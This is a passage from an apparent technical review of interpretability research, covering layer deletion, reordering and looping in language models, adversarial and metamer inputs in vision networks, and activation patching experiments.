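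Much of the other evidence is also observational. To find the neurons of the last two stages, Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding weights to see which tokens the neuron would promote or suppress. Promoting neurons appear from around the midpoint of the network, and suppressing neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. For the first stage, one clear example is an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that attends most strongly from the last token of a long word, such as "shenanigans", to the word's first token. The evidence for the second stage includes a probe that predicts whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" in a robbery. The probe's accuracy peaks in the middle layers, but a probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects.

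The deletions and swaps alone support a rougher division into a fragile beginning, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end. They do not reveal the boundary between the second and third stages, which falls inside the tolerant middle. Lad and colleagues also ran each of five consecutive layers twice, in an order such as 5-5-6-6-7-7, and found that doing this in the second half of a network lowered the entropy of the final prediction. This is consistent with sharpening in the fourth stage, but does not show that the suppressing neurons cause it.

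Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may serve several stages at once, and that individual tokens may follow different routes. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls the four stages a hypothesis.

### What later layers do with earlier results

Top-1 agreement shows whether the output survives a deletion, but not whether later layers were using what the deleted layer produced. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this dependence directly, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. Their procedure has three steps:

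1. Run a prompt normally and record u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l), the update that each layer l adds to the stream.
2. Run the prompt again but skip layer s, so that the stream passes it unchanged. Record the new update ū(l) of every later layer.
3. Compute the relative change, ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖.

A value of 0 means that layer l's update did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the update itself. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and prompts to catch dependences that matter only occasionally.

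Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on them. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the first-half layers for predicting the current token. The second-half layers therefore appear to make important contributions that depend little on one another.

Csordás and colleagues then measured each layer's effect on future tokens separately from its effect on the current one. They skipped layer s at a chosen position and all earlier positions, and measured changes only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. So the first half produces results that the network reuses when it processes later tokens, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction at the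 current position.

The design of a transformer explains part of this pattern. Layer s's output at one position can reach a later position only through attention in a layer above s. The last layer's output therefore cannot affect the processing of later tokens in a given text, and the outputs of the layers just below it can do so only through the few attention layers that remain. The design does not explain why the influence drops near the middle of the network, when dozens of attention layers remain.

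Several other measurements changed at about the same depth. Layer updates became much smaller relative to the stream. In much of the first half they had tended to point against the existing stream, which suggests erasing, but after the midpoint they pointed along it, which suggests strengthening. The logit lens's predictions also began to agree with the final output. Together, these changes make a division at the midpoint more convincing than any one of them would alone. Csordás and colleagues warn, though, that the direction of an update is an imperfect guide, because networks may store many overlapping features in the same vector.

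Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, ran similar interventions on newer models, mainly Qwen3-8B. In some tests they skipped a layer throughout, and in others they skipped it only while the network processed the prompt, then let the network write its answer normally. They also subtracted layer s's update from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that layer, to isolate how the later layer depends directly on s. Removing middle layers caused the largest disturbances in these tests.

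Deleting a layer can alter many later updates and still leave the top prediction unchanged, especially if other components make up for the loss, which is known as self-repair. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore need not conflict with the finding that middle layers are the safest to delete. Lad and colleagues mainly measured predictions on ordinary text, while Zhang and colleagues measured changes inside the network during maths problems.

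Zhang and colleagues think the middle layers turn particular words into abstract rules. To test this, they wrote the same pattern in two vocabularies, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained to recognise such patterns in one vocabulary transferred best to the other when it used the updates of middle layers. The words themselves were also harder to recover from those updates. The interventions show that later layers depend on the middle ones, but the evidence for abstract rules still comes mainly from probes.

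### Harder problems do not use more depth

If layers perform successive steps of reasoning, a problem with more steps should need more layers. The network would also have to perform later steps in later layers, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this using a test called residual erasure. At one token position and one layer, they replaced the residual stream with an average over many GSM8K tokens, which carries no specific information about the problem. If the answer changed, the network still needed something stored at that position. Otherwise, it had already moved the information elsewhere or no longer needed it. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens remained important until about the middle of the network, and those for later steps did not stay important any longer than those for earlier steps. The results were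 less clear for a two-hop question, which requires looking up one fact to find another, but the second half of the network again showed little sign of using the question's tokens.

They also summarised the depth of processing in a single score. If e(l) is the effect of layer l on later computation, then

depth score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

which is the average layer number, weighted by effect. If layer 10 had an effect of 3 and layer 30 an effect of 1, the score would be (30 + 30) / 4 = 15. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of hops in questions from a dataset called MQuAKE, using 20 examples at each level.

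Larger models also did not seem to use their extra depth for new kinds of computation. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the much larger Qwen 2.5 14B to predict the larger model's residual stream. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

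These results are evidence against a flexible pipeline that adds a stage for each step of a problem, but not against a fixed sequence of stages that every problem passes through. They also don't rule out composition. A model that writes out its working can put an intermediate result into the text and use it when producing the next token, so a longer problem may need more tokens instead of more layers. Csordás and colleagues found, however, that small transformers they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer design does not prevent this.

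### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the whole middle of a network at once, without retraining it, which is a larger change than deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours. The title compares layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or leaving it alone. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The table ranks the variants from most to least harmful by median score across several benchmarks.

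| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Repeat the centre | Copies of the single central layer replace all of them |
| Skip | The stream bypasses all of them |
| Parallel | Each receives the same input, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs |
| Reverse | They run from last to first |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order |
| Looped parallel | They run in parallel three times, with the average fed back in each time |

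Models performed better with their middle layers reversed or shuffled than with those layers removed, so the middle layers are still useful when they receive input from a different layer than usual. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers share a common representation, meaning they store information in the residual stream in compatible formats. The first and last few layers do not share this representation.

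The middle layers are not interchangeable, even though they share a format. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one was by far the worst variant, and quickly reduced performance to guessing. Sun and colleagues infer that the middle layers have different functions. Their follow-up suggests that applying the same update repeatedly pushes the stream far outside its normal range, which could also explain the result. Skipping the layers leaves the stream closer to normal, so it can do less harm than repetition even if the layers have similar functions.

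Layer order mattered most for maths and abstract reasoning, and less for tasks such as choosing a plausible end to a sentence. When some of Llama 2's layers ran in parallel on a problem about the cost of clothes, the model set up the right sums but wrote that 42 × 3 is 142. This is evidence that some computations within a single pass depend on order, because layers running in parallel can't use each other's results. Reordering layers degraded performance more in Pythia 6.9B than in Llama 2 or Mistral 7B.

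The looped variant's improvement could come from giving each layer the others' results, from larger updates, or from both. Each layer does receive the others' results on the second and third rounds. But averaging the outputs of M layers divides each layer's update by M, and running the group more times restores the total size of the updates. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, which is consistent with both explanations.

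### Repeating layers in finished models

If the middle layers refine a representation gradually, running them again might refine it further. Researchers have tested this by repeating a block of layers in a trained network, so that the stream passes through layers 10 to 13, for example, and then through them again.

Repeating layers without other changes usually lowers performance. When Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 two or three times, the model performed worse than the original. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tried repeating every possible block of layers in Gemma 2 2B on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and the model always did worse than the unaltered one. They then averaged the looped stream with the normal one to keep it near its usual range. This raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53% with the best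 block, layers 10–13. In the other models, too, the best blocks were roughly 40–60% of the way through.

As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the change that looping produces with random noise of the same size. This gave a score of 68.51%, slightly below the original, which suggests that the content of the extra pass matters, not only the size of the change. However, the 0.78-point gain from looping is smaller than each score's standard error of about 1.3 points, and they chose which block to loop using the same benchmark. The gains on other benchmarks, where they kept the same block, were also small, and Llama 3 8B improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

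*CircuitProbe* (2026) describes earlier work with larger gains, in which duplicating a particular block of layers improved reasoning scores by 5–16%. The best block was layers 7–9 in Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12–14 in Devstral-24B, and no known pattern predicted its location. *CircuitProbe* treats such blocks as "reasoning circuits", but an improvement after repetition does not show that a block works as a unit with a single function. Trying many blocks and reporting the best also makes some improvement likely by chance.

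Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, found no clear benefit from repeating layers. In Qwen3-8B, they repeated a block so that each token made 45 layer passes instead of 36. Accuracy changed from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder maths test (p = 0.74). They also trained models further with a loop, so that the models could learn to use it, and compared each with a copy that had the same training without the loop. The loop raised accuracy from 44.2% to 48.3% in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but did not help models with 4 or 9 billion.

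A model's training history may also affect how it responds to repeated layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports consistent gains from repeating middle blocks in models that had layers added during training and were then adapted to looping in the final phase. These models are closer to networks built to loop than to ordinary trained networks.

If layers simply refine the residual stream, an extra pass should help, or at least do little harm. In ordinary models it often does harm unless something keeps the stream near its normal range. This favours a more limited version of the refinement idea, in which each layer makes an adjustment suited to the input it normally receives.

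### Stages or gradual refinement

In the refinement view, layers repeatedly adjust one shared representation, and depth determines how many adjustments they make. In the stage view, groups of layers have different functions, and later groups need the results of earlier ones. Simple algebra shows that a network can tolerate layer swaps for several reasons, so this tolerance is weaker evidence for refinement than it seems.

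Let f and g be the updates of two adjacent layers, and h the stream that enters them. Running f first gives h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)), and running g first gives h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). The difference between the two results is

[g(h + f(h)) − g(h)] − [f(h + g(h)) − f(h)]

The first bracket is g's response to f's update, and the second is f's response to g's. A swap changes nothing if neither layer responds to the other or if the two responses are equal, as they are when f and g are the same function. If both updates are small, the responses will usually be small. Even a large difference may have little effect on the output if later layers are insensitive to it or compensate for it.

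Deleting f, by contrast, removes both f(h) and g's response to it. A toy network whose stream is a single number, starting at 1, shows how much this depends on the size of the updates.

| | Small updates | Large updates |
|---|---|---|
| Layer f adds | 10% of the current value | 100% of the current value |
| Layer g adds | 0.1 | 1 |
| Normal order, f then g | 1.2 | 3 |
| Swapped order, g then f | 1.21 | 4 |
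| f deleted | 1.1 | 2 |
| Error from the swap | 0.01 | 1 |
| Error from the deletion | 0.1 | 1 |

Both columns use the same kind of operations, and the operations do not commute in either column. Swapping does a tenth as much damage as deletion when the updates are small, but just as much when they are large. The milder effect of swaps in real models may therefore show only that each layer changes the residual stream a little.

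The same doubt applies to the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Its layers may respond little to one another because they work independently, or because each update is small compared with the stream. A control like the one Lys and colleagues used would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could remove layer s's update from a later layer's input and, separately, add a random vector of the same length to the original input. If the later layer responds much more to the removal, it depends on the content of that update. If it responds weakly and about equally to both changes, the researcher could enlarge them and see whether a difference appears.

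Lad and colleagues obtained more direct evidence about function by comparing layer outputs before and after swaps in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. In the region they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output closer to the replaced layer's usual output than to its own. This suggests that the layer's position, and so the state of the stream, largely determined what it did, as refinement predicts. After the midpoint, MLPs kept producing their usual outputs, which had little in common with their neighbours' outputs. These layers seem to have specialised functions that don't depend much on order.

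Both readings can therefore be partly right. The evidence best supports a division between a first half, whose results later layers and later tokens use, and a second half, which works mainly on the current prediction. The evidence for a strict sequence within each half is much weaker, except in tasks such as arithmetic.

Swapping layers that are farther apart could test whether the midpoint is a real boundary. A researcher could swap layers six places apart, for example, using some pairs that lie on one side of the midpoint and others that straddle it. The pairs should be matched for the size of their layers' updates. If the two halves are distinct stages, swaps across the midpoint should do clearly more damage. If the layers only make successive refinements, the damage should depend on distance and update size, with no jump at any particular layer.

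## Inputs optimised to disturb or preserve one layer

A researcher can design an input that affects some layers of a network more than others, without altering the network. Vision scientists have long worked this way because they can rarely alter a living human brain.

One classic experiment tests whether an illusion transfers from one eye to the other. After someone stares at tilted lines, for example, vertical lines look tilted the opposite way. The experimenter shows the tilted lines only to the left eye, then the vertical lines only to the right eye. If the vertical lines still look tilted, at least part of the effect arises after the signals from the two eyes combine. If they look vertical, the effect arises earlier. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, note that such techniques were effective enough to earn the nickname "the psychologists'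 microelectrode".

Such inputs are much easier to design for artificial networks. A researcher can calculate how each pixel of an image affects any activation, adjust every pixel slightly to bring the activations closer to a target, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Three objectives

In the table, φk(x) stands for the activations at layer k on input x, and f(x) for the network's output.

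| Optimised input | What the researcher minimises | Limit on the input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | loss(f(x + ε), wrong label) + c‖ε‖² | The second term keeps the change ε small | Whether a tiny change can alter the output |
| Layer-targeted image | ‖φk(x') − φk(guide)‖² | No pixel value may differ from the source image by more than δ | Whether a tiny change can make layer k respond as it does to a different image |
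| Metamer | ‖φk(x') − φk(x)‖ / ‖φk(x)‖ | None, and x' starts as random noise | What the layers up to k discard |

In a well-known adversarial example, an image classifier correctly identified a photograph of a panda, then labelled an almost identical image a gibbon. This shows that the classifier is fragile, but not where its representations of the two images began to diverge, because the objective used to create the second image measures only the output.

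### Matching a different image at one layer

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered images to produce target activations inside the network instead of a wrong label. They took a source image, such as a car, and a guide image, such as a dog, and altered the car image until its activations at a chosen layer resembled those of the dog image. They changed no colour value by more than 10 on a scale of 255, and the result still looked like the original car to a person.

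Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers. In a test on 100 random source-guide pairs that targeted the seventh layer, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Images reconstructed from the activations of lower layers looked more like the source, while those from higher layers looked more like the guide.

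The method therefore works almost like patching a whole layer, but it does so by changing the input. The later layers receive activations close to the guide's, although the pixels are still close to the source's. In a network like CaffeNet, where no connections skip a layer, the later layers receive no other information, so they should give the guide's label. It is surprising that such a small change to the pixels can produce those activations.

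The altered image does not necessarily exploit a function that the targeted layer learned in training. Sabour and colleagues repeated the optimisation in untrained networks with random weights. The table gives the remaining distance to the guide's activations as a fraction of the distance between source and guide, with δ = 10.

| Targeted layer | Trained | Random orthonormal weights | Ordinary random weights |
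|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Seventh layer | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

One kind of untrained network was as easy to manipulate at the seventh layer as the trained one. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the network's structure may be partly responsible. Anyone using a layer-targeted input as evidence about a learned computation therefore needs an untrained network as a control.

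The altered pixels may also contain signals that the network never meets in practice. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. However, the activations that the targeted layer passed to later layers looked fairly ordinary. In CaffeNet, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images in 71% of cases.

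### How a disturbance grows

To see where two inputs diverge, a researcher can run both and compare their activations at every layer. For a small change, each layer multiplies the difference Δ by its matrix of first derivatives, J:

Δ(l+1) ≈ J(l) Δ(l)

By the last layer, the original change has been multiplied by the product of all these matrices. Optimisation searches for a change that this product stretches a lot, so it can find one that every layer amplifies slightly. Suppose the difference starts at 1% of the size of the activations, and each layer makes it 1.5 times larger. It reaches 5% after four layers, 26% after eight and 58% after ten. A researcher who looks for differences above 50% would place the start of the disturbance at layer 10, although every layer amplified the difference by the same factor.

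Sabour and colleagues measured a similar gradual change in CaffeNet. They divided the number of units active on both the original and the altered image by the number active on at least one.

| Layer | Overlap, ordinary adversarial image | Overlap, layer-targeted image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional | 70% | 33% |
| Seventh (fully connected) | 39% | 12% |

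The overlap falls steadily across layers, without a sudden drop at any one layer. However, simple amplification does not fully explain layer-targeted images, which depend on nonlinear effects that the formula for small changes leaves out. When Sabour and colleagues optimised the image using a linear approximation of the network around the source, at least 80% of the distance to the guide always remained. With the real network, 50% or less remained even at the second convolutional layer, if they allowed large enough pixel changes.

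In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) used a different measure in AlexNet, a similar eight-layer classifier. They made two altered versions of each of 40 photographs. One looked unchanged to people, but the network mislabelled it with over 99% confidence. The network labelled the other correctly with similar confidence, although it looked like noise to people.

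For each layer, Zhang and colleagues calculated how different the activations were for every pair of photographs, did the same for each set of altered images, and correlated each altered set's results with those for the original photographs. From layer to layer, the correlation fell for the adversarial photographs and rose for the noise images, though it was higher for the noise images only in the output layer. They infer that the final transformation reverses which set is more like the originals. But the two correlations were already statistically indistinguishable at the seventh layer (p = 0.375), so the reversal looks more like the end of a gradual trend than a change produced by the last layer alone.

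Measuring a single late layer would not show how a disturbance developed through the earlier ones. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, in the last convolutional layer, most adversarial images lie unusually close to real images of the target class. The disturbance could have begun in that layer or been growing since the first. A random change of the same size is a useful comparison because it shows how much each layer amplifies changes that nobody has optimised.

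### Metamers and what a layer discards

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A metamer for a network is an input that differs from a reference input but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer.

For example, a toy layer might receive three numbers and output (x₁ + x₂, x₃). The inputs (3, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 5) are metamers for this layer because both give (4, 5). The layer discards the difference between x₁ and x₂, and no later layer can recover it. The set of exact metamers can therefore only stay the same or grow with depth, provided nothing bypasses the matched layer.

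Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this idea to compare networks with people. They started from random noise and optimised it to match the activations that a real image or sound produced at one layer. In networks with residual connections, they matched activations only at points where all the branches rejoin, so that no information could bypass the matched activations. They accepted the result as a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs matched each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original. They then asked people to classify the metamers.

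| | Vision | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 10 object classifiers | 2 word recognisers |
| Task for people | Choose one of 16 categories | Name the word in the middle of a clip, from 793 options |
| Participants | 22 for five networks, 21 for the other five | 20 |
| Chance accuracy | 6.25% | 0.13% |

People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. People's accuracy fell with depth and was near chance for the last layers of the vision networks, although the networks still classified the same metamers correctly. Metamers of spoken words from late layers sounded like noise. Accuracy also fell with depth for four vision networks trained without category labels, so labelled training does not explain the decline.

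By the late layers, then, these networks have discarded information that people need to recognise the object or word. A late metamer can look like noise simply because the layer doesn't constrain most of the image, so its appearance doesn't show that the networks recognise objects by a hidden pattern in the noise. In the toy layer, for example, if the optimisation starts from the noise (0, 6, 1) with a target output of (4, 5), each step changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, because they affect the output equally. The result is (−1, 5, 5), where the gap of 6 between x₁ and x₂ is left over from the starting noise.

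Metamers also measure the combined effect of every layer up to the matched one. If human recognition drops between metamers matched at layer 5 and those matched at layer 6, layer 6 probably discarded information useful to people. If recognition declines a little at every layer, as it often might, there is no natural boundary between stages.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly, made late metamers easier for people to recognise. This held for every vision network they trained this way and for most of the hearing networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. People still recognised late metamers from adversarially trained networks much less well than natural images.

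Resistance to attack does not itself explain the improvement. Across 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between resistance and human recognition was only 0.31 (p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but people recognised metamers from one much more easily. Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks, and found that other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet. The information a late layer discards is therefore partly specific to the individual network rather than required by the task.

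### Metamers for several networks, for graphs and for people

If the quirks of individual networks make metamers unrecognisable, optimising one image for several networks at once should make it easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, did this by switching between networks every few optimisation steps, then tested the images on about 25 other networks. Average accuracy on metamers from late layers was 42%, whereas in earlier experiments it was usually below 20%. The method worked well with groups of convolutional networks but not with groups of standard vision transformers.

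An image that has to match four networks is more constrained than an image that has to match one, so the result doesn't mean that any one late layer keeps more information than Feather and colleagues found. The optimisation also affects accuracy, which was 48% for early layers and 55% for middle ones, even though exact early metamers should be at least as close to the original as later ones.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks that process linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations. They give a formula for the number of independent directions in which a small change to an item's input goes unnoticed:

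dimension of the metamer set = d − r

Here d is the number of input values, and r is the rank of the layer's matrix of first derivatives, meaning the number of independent input directions that affect its output. The toy layer has d = 3 and r = 2, which leaves one free direction.

Xu and colleagues kept the links fixed and changed the items' features while matching the first layer's original activations. On the Cora dataset, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to 0.15 with the originals, but six types of network kept 95–97% of their predicted labels. The other labels changed because the match was imperfect; an exact match would have preserved them all. In four-layer networks, the mismatch between features and labels grew as the researchers targeted deeper layers.

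Xu and colleagues had no such success when they changed the links instead. By their measure, the optimised graphs were almost identical to the originals, but only about 80% of labels stayed the same. They suggest that structural metamers do not exist for the two networks they tested. Failing to find any doesn't prove this, especially since each link must be either present or absent, which makes gradient-based optimisation harder.

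In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) tested how much metamers depend on the network used to make them. They used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict brain activity in two visual areas, then made 9,000 images that each preserved one family's predictions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and −1 is the average difference between unrelated images, the mean score was −0.09 within the same family and −0.41 in other families. Even models of the same brain area therefore make different predictions about which changes to an image leave that area's activity unchanged.

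Scene metamers for people require a different approach because nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, tracked 45 people's eyes while they looked at a scene. An image generator produced a new version from a blurred copy of the whole scene and the details at the points where each person had looked. Five seconds later, the person saw the new version for a fifth of a second and judged whether it was the same scene. They answered "same" 29.4% of the time.

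Raina and colleagues compared the original and generated scenes using early, middle and late layers of a network whose activations resemble those of the human visual system. Greater similarity at any of these depths was associated with more "same" answers, which suggests that the judgement depends on more than one level of processing. However, similarities at different depths tend to rise together, and the generator did not hold one level fixed while changing another. A selected set of low-, middle- and high-level features explained only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

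### Ordinary sentences that break a proposed circuit

An optimised image may exploit something irrelevant to normal use. One way to avoid this is to search only among ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this approach to test circuits in language models. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Researchers had usually judged circuits by average performance, which can hide rare but serious failures.

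For each pair of clean and counterfactual inputs, the test has three steps:

1. Run the full model on the clean input and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again, but replace the signal along every connection outside the circuit with the signal from the counterfactual input.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

If the circuit is the whole mechanism, the replacement should make little difference. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 counterfactual inputs and ranked the million results. They used no gradients, and every sentence followed the task's usual template.

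| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair | Mean KL with closely matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Name the next function parameter to describe | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Complete a date range with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

In the worst-case input for the name task, Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. The full model correctly predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit predicted "them". The date circuit was much more reliable, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

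The choice of counterfactual explains much of the average error. In the main test, the two sentences could differ in the object and place as well as the names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the object and place the same, the mean divergence on the name task fell from 5.15 to 0.59. They defend the looser pairing by arguing that the steps in the published explanation of the circuit, which find, compare and suppress names, should not depend on the object. Even with matched pairs, the worst pair's divergence was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and in the worst cases the circuit confidently gave the wrong name.

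Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the name circuit become active when the object is romantic, because six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Those ten pairs are weak evidence on their own, since they contain only six different clean sentences, three of which are about a basketball, and the whole dataset has only eight objects. However, they also report further evidence for the pattern. In the parameter task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one counterfactual input, which suggests that the substituted signals themselves pushed the circuit towards a wrong answer.

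Random sampling also allows a statistical guarantee that optimisation does not. With 1,282 independent samples, the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. This guarantee applies only to inputs from the same template and does not bound the worst case. The test measures only the final output, so it can show that a proposed circuit is incomplete but not which step is missing. To find that step, a researcher could take one of the failing sentences and restore the clean signals outside the circuit a few at a time until the output is the right name again.

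## Moving activations between two inputs that differ in one respect

Patching activations between two inputs that differ in one respect tests one variable at a time, whereas deleting a layer removes everything the layer does. Repeating the patch at every layer and token position shows where that variable affects the answer, which suggests where it might move from one stage to the next.

### A patching experiment step by step

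Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model uses the identity of a landmark to name its city.

1. Choose the variable, which here is the landmark.
2. Write two prompts that differ in that variable and as little else as possible, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. If the two names differ in length, the researcher has to find another landmark.
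3. Check that the model answers both prompts correctly.
4. Run both prompts and store (cache) the activations.
5. Rerun one prompt, but at one layer and one token position substitute the stored activation from the other prompt.
6. Score the change in the output, usually as a change in logit difference.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for every layer and position, then do the same for many pairs and average the scores.

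The result is a grid of scores, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. If the researcher patches the whole residual stream and the prompts differ in a single token, two of the scores are known in advance. Patching the changed token before the first layer is the same as changing the prompt, and patching the final position after the last layer copies the other prompt's output, so both produce the complete effect. The researcher learns from the scores in between, which show where the effect moves from the changed token to other positions.

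Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, traced how information from a changed word moves through a model. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", changing "successful" to "available" changes who "he" is. They hid the pronoun and measured which name the model preferred in its place. The model was ALBERT, a transformer that uses context on both sides of each word. In early layers, swapping the vector at the changed word between the two sentences reversed the model's preference, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the pronoun's position started to matter at layer 6, swaps at other words in the sentence at layer 7, and swaps at the two names at layer 9.

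ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so its layers cannot have learned different functions. The changes with depth must come from differences in the activations each layer receives, which shows that different steps in a computation need not use different weights.

Step 3 limits what such results cover. ALBERT chose the right name in both sentences for only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, and the main analysis used only pairs that it got right. The grid therefore shows how the model processes sentences when it succeeds, which is weak evidence of how it usually handles them.

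### The pair of inputs defines the question

Yamakoshi and colleagues also wrote control pairs. In one set, the changed words were synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", so the pronoun's meaning stayed the same. Swapping activations between these sentences had no significant effect, which suggests that the earlier effects did not come merely from inserting a different word.

In another set, grammar alone determined the answer. The sentence began "They tried to call George", and a later verb was either "weren't" or "wasn't". The effect went more directly from that verb to the pronoun than in the original sentences, and the pronoun's position had the largest effect from about layer 7. In the original sentences, the names' positions still had a larger effect than the pronoun's at layer 11. The model can therefore reach the same kind of answer in different ways, and a single set of sentences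 would have shown only one of them.

Even for a single sentence, the choice of word to change affects which components look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected at most one of the three. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method detected all three. They attribute this to the first change tracing which name is repeated and the second tracing the names themselves.

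Instead of writing a second prompt, some researchers add random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the important tokens until the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restore clean activations one at a time. This avoids having to find a matching landmark, but noise and token replacement can identify different components as important, because noise removes information without putting an alternative in its place.

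On clean prompts, the three copying heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After token replacement, they did the same with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the earlier heads that normally direct this attention. After token replacement, this brought the logit difference fully back to its clean value, but after noise it recovered only about half. A researcher who relied on noise would therefore underestimate how much those earlier heads matter. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where a suitable token exists.

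### Factual recall and the editing mismatch

In one of the best-known patching experiments, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and restored clean activations to see which ones recovered the correct answer. They called this causal tracing. Restoring MLP outputs helped most in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and they proposed that the network looks up the fact there. They then changed facts by editing MLP weights in that region, which seemed to confirm the location.

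The location depended on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but token replacement did not. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak even with noise, and the peak for five layers together was 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects.

The importance of the subject's last token also depended on the score. The table gives the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

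| Change to the prompt | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the input was corrupted with noise and the effect was measured by logit difference, the middle tokens had more effect than the last one. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that noise produces false peaks. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak. But a stage that appears with one method and nearly disappears with another needs further evidence.

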